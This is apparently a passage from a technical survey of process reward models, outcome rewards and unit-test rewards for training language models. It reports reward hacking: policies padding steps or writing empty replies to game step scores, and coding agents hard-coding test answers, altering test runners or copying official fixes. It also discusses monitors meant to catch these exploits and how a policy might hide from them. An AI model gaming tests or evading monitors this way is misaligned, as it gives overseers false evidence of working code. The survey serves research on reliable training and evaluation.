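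Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps, half from logic exercises and half from formal proofs about word problems at GSM8K level. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on them made it better at judging ordinary written steps on *ProcessBench*. The chance that it scored a random correct step above a random wrong one rose from 75.9% to 85.8%. The benefit for choosing solutions was smaller, with average best-of-7 accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rising from 64.8% to 66.2%.

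Formal labels can also make a PRM too strict. In one MATH solution, a step rounds 5.444… to 5.44 on the way to finding a whole number between 4.2 and 5.44. The rounding is harmless, but fine-tuning lowered a Llama model's score for the step from 1.00 to 0.68.

### Learning to check steps from the outcome alone

Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that an ORM trained only on final answers agreed well with human step labels. Fan and colleagues used this effect as the basis for a training method, TIPS. A model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then predicts whether the solution is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels get no reward of their own, but GRPO reinforces the entire response, including the written checks that led to a right prediction.

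With 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions, TIPS raised the *ProcessBench* score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2. In the same tests, GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3 when prompted to find errors, while o1-mini scored highest of the four at 87.9. Most of the gain from training the non-reasoning version of the model depended on written reasoning. Its score rose by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning and by 0.7 points when it gave only labels.

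Fan and colleagues explain the result with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information that the written reasoning *Z* contains about the true step labels *Y*, beyond what the model got from reading the solution (*R*). The right side contains the initial uncertainty about the outcome *D*, the uncertainty due to the model's error rate *P*<sub>e</sub>, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if all the step labels were known. If half the solutions are correct and the model cannot tell which at first, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. An error rate of 10% subtracts 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about them.

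But those 0.53 bits do not necessarily identify where the error is. Reasoning can satisfy the inequality by showing only that there is an error, and this seems to have happened in one experiment. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at predicting outcomes, while its *ProcessBench* score peaked early and then fell. A version of the model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. Gains were also smaller for agents that use tools (2.5 to 5.4 points), because an agent can fail by leaving out an action without taking any step that is clearly wrong.

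### From problems people can label to harder ones

All of these methods except formal checking require correct final answers. For problems where people can supply neither answers nor step labels, a developer has to rely on a PRM trained on easier problems, which may not work on harder ones. In 2024 Sun and colleagues tested this by training reward models on the three easiest levels of the MATH dataset and using them on the two hardest. The reward models still helped to select correct solutions.

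Zhang and colleagues' comparison also shows how a PRM trained on PRM800K, which covers only MATH problems, performs on harder ones. The PRM located 48.0% of the errors in MATH solutions, 35.7% in OlympiadBench and 29.8% in Omni-MATH. Its accuracy on error-free solutions hardly fell, from 90.1% to about 86%. On harder problems, then, the PRM mainly missed more errors, which is more dangerous than rejecting correct solutions when nobody can check its judgments.

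Formal labels seem to transfer better. The mathematical half of the data from Kamoi and colleagues was at grade-school level, but fine-tuning improved the Qwen model's score for separating correct steps from wrong ones about as much on Omni-MATH (73.6 to 84.5) as on GSM8K (75.5 to 86.6). It did not help the model choose answers to the hardest problems, past AIME questions, where best-of-7 accuracy was 12.4% before fine-tuning and 12.0% after.

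Even Omni-MATH contains only problems that people can label, at least when they have a reference solution. *ProcessBench* acknowledges that some of the solutions it discarded because its experts disagreed may have been too hard for them to judge. Any such solutions would be the most relevant here, but the benchmark has no labels for them.

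## Training a model against step scores

A PRM that ranks finished solutions can only pick from what the policy has already written. If its scores are used as the reward, training changes what the policy writes and moves it towards any text the PRM overrates. A scoring flaw that makes best-of-N choose wrongly on a few problems can then lead the policy to produce the overrated text routinely. The rule for combining step scores also matters far more in training than in ranking.

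### Sum, minimum and progress

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. If a solution has step scores *r*₁ to *r*<sub>n</sub>, the credit for step *t* is the sum from that step on:

$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i$$

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with the minimum. If *w* is the lowest-scoring step, then

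$$G_t^{\text{min}} = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Each step up to the lowest-scoring one gets that step's score, and later steps get nothing. In practice, the method approximates this by weighting low scores very heavily and then summing as usual. With the settings used, a step that scores −0.5 gets about 1.2 million times the weight of a step that scores 0.9.

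A progress reward measures the change that a step makes to the chance *V* of success, where *V* is the probability that some fixed reference model would finish the solution correctly:

$$p_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to any true line and −0.5 to each of the three steps in response B, the wrong solution to the cookie problem. The reference model solves the problem 60% of the time from the start. The policy can also write true lines that don't help solve the problem, such as "Beth is sharing her cookies."

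| What the policy writes | Sum | Minimum | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, three sound steps | 2.7 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Response A with three empty lines | 5.4 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Response B with six empty lines | 3.9 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| One empty line and no answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

When step scores are summed, padding doubles the reward for a correct solution, and a padded wrong solution earns more than a concise correct one. Taking the minimum removes the incentive to pad, but it gives a single empty line the same reward as a full solution, because further steps can lower the minimum but never raise it. The progress reward handles all four cases, since an empty line leaves the chance of success unchanged and stopping without an answer reduces it to zero.

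Total progress always equals the final result (1 or 0) minus the starting chance, so it ranks finished solutions exactly as an answer key does. Its advantage is crediting the steps that made the difference. It also shares the answer key's main weakness, since response C, despite its faulty addition, gets the same +0.4 as response A.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that a policy that is optimal for progress rewards is also optimal for the original goal, whichever reference model supplies the estimates. This is not true if the reward for a step is the chance of success itself, which Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate. Each empty line at the start of the cookie solution would then earn another 0.6. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the best policy under such a reward falls short of the true optimum by at least a third of the maximum reward.

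### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without a PRM

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 tried PRMs and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling does not scale.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking. Retraining it takes more resources and complicates the whole process.

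The developers agree that a PRM is good at reranking samples and guiding a search, but they found that its benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computation. They say this is one team's experience and doesn't rule out using PRMs to produce good reasoning models. They report no measurements, so it is hard to tell whether a better PRM or a different way of combining scores would have changed the result.

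### Training with the minimum

In an experiment missing from the DeepSeek account, Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three small Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. They also trained the models with the answer key alone, and with the PRM plus the answers to a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Both PRM columns use the minimum rule.

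| Base model | Before training | Answer key only | PRM only | PRM and 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training with a process reward model (PRM) alone worked about as well as training with the answer key, and runs with a PRM needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Combining the PRM with a few answers from the key gave every model its best average score.

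The combined reward scored 53.3%, but most of its lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions on which it scored 82.5% and the other two rewards scored 60%. Without AMC23, it leads the answer key by only 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though by about 3.5 points for the other two models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, so the differences between rewards are more informative than the gains over the base model.

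With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had dropped to around 30%, below where the model started. One nine-step solution from training shows why. Its first three steps only plan the work, and the PRM gave them high scores (0.97, 0.75 and 0.99). The first mistake is in the fifth step. Summing gave the three planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave negative credit to all six steps that attempted the solution, so the policy learned to plan without ever solving the problem. The minimum gave all nine steps negative credit, with the largest penalty on the fifth.

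Cheng and colleagues saw two other exploits:

- **One enormous step.** One way of calculating the baseline penalised solutions with more steps, so the policy put everything into a single step. This bears out DeepSeek's first objection, because the policy itself decides where its steps begin and end.
- **No solution at all.** The policy wrote "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing whether anything will follow, so it gave these responses high scores.

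The minimum delayed hacking but did not prevent it in any run that relied on the PRM alone. One such run declined sharply at training step 270 while its PRM scores kept rising. The table reports the best saved version of each model, so the PRM-only column does not show this decline. Training stayed stable when a tenth of the problems had answers, which suggests that even a small share of answers can prevent hacking.

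Checking final answers did not prevent every failure. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process reward model's scores, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving such solutions a reward of zero, but the policy began to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

There is less evidence on progress rewards. The implicit rewards in the PRIME training method are similar, since each one is the change in a running estimate of success. A model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRIME averaged 48.9% in the same comparison, while two models trained on answers alone averaged 48.3% and 48.0%. The training data differed, so a gap this small is weak evidence about the method's effect.

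### Counting the reasoning only when the program works

For code, *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards good reasoning only if the program that follows passes its tests. The method, called Posterior-GRPO in an earlier version of the paper, scores the reasoning as a whole, not step by step.

To train the reward model, the researchers had a language model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce improved and deliberately damaged versions. The damage might be a factual error or a gap in the logic. The reward model learned from pairs of these versions to give the better one a higher score, between 0 and 1. The policy's reward is then

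$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1] \times R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

where *R*<sub>tests</sub> is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the policy writes four programs for a hard problem, all of them fail, and their reasoning scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Because the reasoning score counts only when a program passes, all four get the same reward and the problem has no effect on training. If the score always counted, GRPO would give the last program an advantage of 1.34 and reinforce an attempt that does not work. When all four programs pass, the reasoning scores count, so the policy can learn from the group even though the test results are the same.

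Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% on a set of coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after GRPO that rewarded only test results and format, and 58.5% after GRPO that also used the reasoning reward. The same reward model also raised a mathematics model's average from 48.0% to 51.5%, but the MATH-500 score did not change, and the gain on AIME was two questions out of 30.

The reward model preferred the sounder reasoning trace in only 62.6% of 219 pairs that people had checked, where guessing would give 50%. This unreliability may be why the condition matters so much. When Fan and colleagues added the reasoning score unconditionally, it rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while the policy's coding performance stagnated. Weighting the score by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict condition.

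Other methods attach rewards to parts of the program itself. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) penalises individual lines of web applications and spreads each penalty over nearby lines. It bases the penalties on compiler messages, a program that flags suspect code and a language-model judge. Compiler messages are harder to game than a learned score, but they cover only some kinds of mistake. *The Imitation Game* (2026) gives partial credit on reasoning problems generated from code, based on each problem's multi-step structure. It compares this method with two PRMs trained only on mathematics, and notes that such training makes them less useful as rewards for other kinds of reasoning.

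### Is outcome feedback really harder to learn from?

Jia and colleagues argue that process feedback has less of a statistical advantage than it seems to. Its intuitive appeal is that it can identify which step of a 20-step solution went wrong, while a wrong final answer cannot. They consider a fixed set of recorded attempts in which the learner sees only the total reward for each attempt, not the reward for each step. The learner fits a model of the step rewards so that their sums match the totals, then uses the fitted rewards as if they were real step labels.

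The obvious worry is that errors could cancel. The fitted model might overrate one step and underrate the next by the same amount, so that the total is still right. But if other attempts reach the same midpoint by a different route, their totals will be wrong and expose the error. With *n* recorded attempts of *H* steps each, the error in estimating a new policy's total reward is at most on the order of

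$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where |*R*| is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the permitted chance of failure. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some situation and how often the recorded attempts did. The bound grows only polynomially with the number of steps, so outcome feedback is not exponentially worse than process feedback. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the algorithms.

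The conclusion depends on assumptions that fit language models poorly. The most important is that different routes pass through the same situations, as when many sequences of moves in a board game lead to the same position. For a language model, the situation is usually all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in their first line have no later situations in common. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to write the whole solution, and *C* is just as large. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in a related analysis that coverage of steps in this setting amounts to coverage of entire solutions.

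The total must also be a sum of step rewards. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that even in this favourable case, outcome feedback adds an unavoidable factor of *H*, the number of steps, to the error. Reaching the same accuracy therefore takes about *H*² times as many attempts, or 400 times for 20 steps. If an attempt succeeds only when every step does, as in a proof, the number of attempts needed can grow as 2<sup>*H*</sup>. For example, if a lock opens only when all 20 of its two-way switches are right, a failed attempt rules out just one of 2<sup>20</sup> settings, whereas feedback on each switch would reveal the right setting after one attempt.

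Finally, the recorded attempts must already cover what a good policy would do. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that must gather its own attempts in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They give an efficient algorithm for many such tasks, but also construct a two-step task in which outcome feedback needs exponentially more attempts than step feedback as the number of parameters in the reward function grows.

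These are worst cases, and a pretrained model rarely starts from one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could already solve some AIME problems before its training, so there was often a correct answer to reward. Step feedback should matter most on problems the policy never solves, where every attempt gets the same reward of zero. All of these theorems assume that process feedback gives each step's true reward, perhaps with random noise. They do not cover a PRM whose errors the policy can learn to exploit, which was DeepSeek's third objection.

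### What the reward does to the written reasoning

The safety argument for process feedback is that it rewards reasoning people endorse. The grade-school math experiment by Uesato and colleagues gives this argument some support, because training on PRM scores produced a low trace error. However, training on ORM scores did equally well.

The objection is that a PRM scores only the text the policy writes, which may not be what produces the answer. *ReasoningFlow* found that most errors in long reasoning traces go unused, so penalising them could remove them from the text without changing the computation behind the answer. A developer who later reads the reasoning to look for deception or shortcuts would then have worse evidence, because training would have selected for text that looks sound.

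The coding experiment shows how this could happen. Its reward model is given the problem and the reasoning but never the program, so its score cannot reflect whether the program follows from the reasoning. The condition that Fan and colleagues impose ensures only that the program passes, although they say it enforces consistency between the program and the reasoning. Their own results include programs that passed despite flawed reasoning and programs that failed despite sound reasoning. In the version without the condition, which came closest to the outcome critics fear, reasoning scores were near the maximum with no matching improvement in the code.

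Besides the reward, the examples a model is trained on shape how it writes its reasoning. Before the main training of DeepSeek-R1, people rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote more examples to match. *DeepSeek-R1* says the aim was mainly to improve the product, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. The paper also warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects the developers' choices rather than human-like intelligence.

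None of these experiments tested whether the written steps determine the answer. Researchers could test this by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes, both before and after training on step scores. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward avoids direct pressure to make it look good, but people may still find it hard to follow, as with R1-Zero's reasoning.

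## Unit tests as feedback on code

A unit test runs part of a program on an input and compares the result with the one a developer expects. Programmers write tests to catch their own mistakes, so many existed before anyone trained a language model on code. With unit tests, as with an answer key in mathematics, work can be checked without a rater or a learned score. But tests can't check a program as completely as a key checks the one answer a mathematics problem usually has, because a program has to work on far more inputs than anyone can test.

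### From test results to a reward

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns True for leap years and False for all others, and the policy writes this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function is wrong, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. It gives the right result for 2024, 2023 and 2000, so it passes a test suite that checks only those three years. Adding a test for 1900 exposes the mistake.

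Developers can turn test results into a reward in two main ways. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, while a fractional reward is the share of tests passed. With the three weak tests, the function gets 1 under both. Adding the fourth test lowers its all-or-nothing reward to 0 and its fractional reward to 0.75. The table shows the advantages GRPO calculates if the policy writes this function and three others in the same group.

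| Program | Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Fractional reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full leap-year rule | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.18 |
| Divisible by 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Always returns False | 2 of 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| Crashes | 0 of 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.52 |

The fractional reward makes a wrong program more likely, and it gives half marks to a function that ignores the year. However, it helps on hard problems. If none of the four programs were right, the all-or-nothing rewards would all be 0 and the policy would learn nothing, while the fractional reward would still favour the program that was nearly right over the one that crashed.

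On real software, the fraction of tests passed can make poor code changes look good. Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, examined the changes that one coding agent (a model that can edit files and run commands) made to existing programs. About 85% of individual tests passed, but only about 31% of the changes passed all of their tests.

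CodeRL, which Salesforce researchers introduced in 2022, used a four-level reward. A program that did not compile got the lowest reward, one that crashed got a slightly higher one, and one that ran but failed a test got a higher one still. Only a program that passed every test got a positive reward. A second network learned to predict these outcomes, which let the researchers assign credit to individual tokens. In 2023, PPOCoder added a reward for structural similarity to a reference program. RLTF, also from 2023, added a reward that rose with the share of tests passed and penalties for the lines that caused an error. These methods worked on short, self-contained problems such as those in APPS. Later reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were trained on test results at a much larger scale.

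### Training on real repositories

Many newer training tasks come from repositories, the shared collections of files where developers keep a project's code. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue", and a developer answers with a "pull request", a proposed change that often contains a fix and new tests. The code change itself is called a patch.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's model developers turn pull requests into training tasks. An automated pipeline separates the fix from the tests and restores the repository to its earlier state. The agent then tries to resolve the issue, and a script runs the tests and returns a pass or a fail as the reward. Before using a task, the pipeline confirms that the script fails on the old code and passes with the original fix applied. This shows that the tests distinguish those two versions, but not that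 they will give the correct result for the agent's solution, which may differ from both.

The team therefore built a model-based judge to look for vague task descriptions and tests that do not match the description. The judge can explore the repository and run commands. On tasks that people had labelled, it was better at recognising clear descriptions than well-matched tests, even when it could see the developers' fix. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 90.8 for descriptions and 81.2 for tests. Checking the tests is harder because the judge has to work out from the source code which behaviour they cover.

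Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it often solved. A developer who keeps only the tasks with the lowest success rates, hoping to train on hard problems, may therefore collect broken ones. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

### Wrong programs that pass

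All three benchmarks follow the design of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark with tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. Each task has one set of tests that fail before the official fix and pass after it, and another set that pass both before and after. The second set checks that a patch has not broken anything else. The agent sees the issue and the old code but not the tests, and its patch must pass both sets.

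*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example of a false positive from Django, a framework for building websites. The official change concerns `escape()`, which makes text safe to display on a web page, and also affects `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links. A patch that changes `escape()` but not `urlize()` passes every existing test, because the tests check only what `escape()` returns.

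Researchers can estimate how common such cases are by writing more tests and rerunning old patches. EvalPlus did this in 2023 for HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, and the models' pass rates fell. *UTBoost* (2025) generated extra tests for SWE-bench and found 36 tasks whose original tests were insufficient. The benchmark's Lite subset contains 23 of these tasks and its Verified subset contains 26, with some in both. Among patches for these tasks that had passed the original tests, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong in Lite and 92 of 584 (15.7%) were wrong in Verified.

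These percentages cover only tasks with known gaps in their tests, so they overstate the error rate among all passing patches. But the new tests can also miss mistakes, so the count of wrong patches is a minimum.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes code that the tests never run from code that they run without checking what matters. As an example of the first, the Django tests never call `urlize()`. To address the second, the method generates plausible but incorrect patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests that reject them. It also tries to avoid tests that depend on details of the official fix, since those would reject other valid solutions.

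Agents can also introduce errors by changing more than the fix requires. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that, among patches that passed the tests but were certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they made faulty extra changes to the program's behaviour. Tests written for the official fix are unlikely to cover changes that its developers never made.

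### Right programs that fail

A fifth leap-year test might require a particular error message for any year before 1583, the first full year of the modern calendar. If the task does not mention the message, a function that follows the leap-year rule correctly will fail that test. Under an all-or-nothing reward, it gets the same 0 as a program that crashes.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 professional developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for this kind of fault. They rated how vague each task's description was and how unfair its tests were, each from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant the task was unsuitable. The developers first had to pass a qualifying test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating.

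By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had vague descriptions and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons, and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

In one rejected task, a user had reported in an issue that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting called `copy`. The tests required a warning that the setting was deprecated, in the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. An agent that made the setting work, as the issue seems to request, would fail the tests.

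Keeping the most severe of three ratings raises the percentages. If the developers had rated independently and each had objected to only 27% of the test suites, 61.1% of the suites would have received at least one objection. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set had more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones.

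The screening did much less to catch tests that let wrong patches pass. The developers rated whether tests would reject valid solutions, but could report weak tests only in a free-text field for other problems. This helps explain why *UTBoost* later found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 verified tasks.

### OpenAI's later audits

By early 2026 the best models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaws they reported.

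The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- **Unstated implementation details (35.5%).** In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test can run.
- **Unstated features (18.8%).** One pull request fixed three issues in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
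- **Other faults (5.1%).**

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, and the tasks that OpenAI did not audit may include more flawed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

Unfair tests can also make a pass better evidence of memorisation than of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify, but the model's written reasoning mentioned it as part of a later version of Django. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the benchmark's fixes or descriptions from memory.

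OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation later the same year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

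The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best-scoring model must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests are weak, its code happens to meet an unstated requirement, or it was exposed to the solution. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

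### What maintainers would accept

Even a patch that works may not be good enough for the maintainers who look after a project. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

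The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. To adjust for the strictness and inconsistency of the reviews, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the models' scores on the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

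Some patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which tests rarely measure. Others broke other code or did not fix the issue, so their passing scores were false positives in the strict sense. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after such a review. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The result is therefore better evidence of what a passing score means than of what agents could achieve with feedback.

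The maintainers found few false negatives. They reviewed 31 patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch in only one task. This does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's finding of 82 flawed tasks, because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a valid solution, while the maintainers checked whether particular rejected patches were valid. A patch can be wrong even when its tests are unfair. The maintainers' sample was also small and did not focus on tasks that a strong model kept failing.

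Developers' reactions during ordinary work can show problems that no test covers. The Qwen team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at its company used a coding assistant, and had a language model label how the engineers responded to each piece of work. After the initial requests, 76.6% of responses were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied users usually moved on to the next request. Faulty execution accounted for 56.6% of the complaints and misunderstood requests for 21.1%. Tests can catch faulty execution, but they catch a misunderstood request only if whoever wrote them understood the request better than the assistant did.

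### How models exploit tests

A policy can learn to produce false positives by writing special cases for the tested inputs, changing the tests or the program that runs them, or finding the official solution instead of working one out.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often models exploit unit tests by giving them tasks whose tests no correct program can pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which used the benchmark in experiments with more than 20,000 agents, explains that one expected value in the visible tests is wrong. A correct program therefore fails, and a program that passes must have exploited the test. *ImpossibleBench* found that frontier models frequently exploited the tests, and that stronger models generally did so more often.

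Later models still exploit unit tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model exploited tests at a rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt told the models not to exploit the tests, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

Coding agents exploit tests much less often when an honest solution can pass them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also contained some of the tests. On the 145 clear problems, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers to specific tests once, Anthropic's Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI never. On the other nine, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the task, the counts were four,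 three and two.

Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large for all three agents. The difference suggests that unfair tests can harm training beyond withholding deserved rewards. If correct solutions always fail, only attempts that exploit the test or happen to match its hidden requirement earn a reward, and training will reinforce them. Screening tasks for fairness may therefore also reduce exploitation.

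The Qwen team removed later fixes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it, then examined what its agents did during training. The table shows how often some suspicious behaviours occurred and how often attempts that included them passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
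| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Altering the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up fixes elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the official solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The team takes the low pass rates for the first three behaviours as a sign that its precautions had removed much of the benefit of those behaviours. This is plausible, but the rates may also be low because agents are more likely to try these behaviours on tasks they are already failing. Retrieving the solution was the rarest behaviour and the most successful, so training would tend to make it more common.

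### Hidden tests and other countermeasures

The obvious defence against special-casing is to keep some tests hidden. *EvilGenie* withheld up to 10 tests per problem, and no program with hardcoded answers passed them on the clear problems. But the hidden tests also failed legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and they did not catch three programs by Claude Code that used a shortcut that happened to work on both the visible and hidden inputs. Language models that read the code detected exploitation more reliably, although the comparison covers only 12 confirmed cases.

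Hidden tests find more errors when they differ in kind from the visible ones. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 systems from scratch, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them as a user would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The task description requires these combinations, so a complete program should pass both sets.

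Nearly all the agents got close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests were often much lower. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised repeated attempts. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among those with over 25,000. More attempts did not reliably reduce the gap. In an extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up stored answers to the visible tests.

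Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad for most purposes. An agent that builds each feature in good faith but fails to make them work together has written a buggy program and has not necessarily exploited anything. Weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, probably because bugs like these also widen the gap. Stronger models exploited more tests in *ImpossibleBench*, probably because an agent must be able to find an exploit to score on that measure.

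Hidden tests cannot show whether an agent copied the official solution, because a correct copy also passes them. The Qwen team therefore trained with a monitor that reads the agent's commands, file edits and network use, and lowers the reward when it finds a known exploit. Between rounds of training, a model reviews new attempts for exploits not yet on the monitor's list, and the team adds those that recur.

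| Average over three SWE-bench versions | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with a flagged exploit | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, with no flagged exploit | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained with the monitor has a lower total score, so test results alone would favor the model trained without it. The gain in clean passes suggests that the policy learned to solve problems it would otherwise have bypassed. But the monitor used in training also classified the passes as clean or not, so a policy that had learned to hide its exploits from the monitor would produce similar numbers. An independent review of a sample of passing attempts would be a stronger test.

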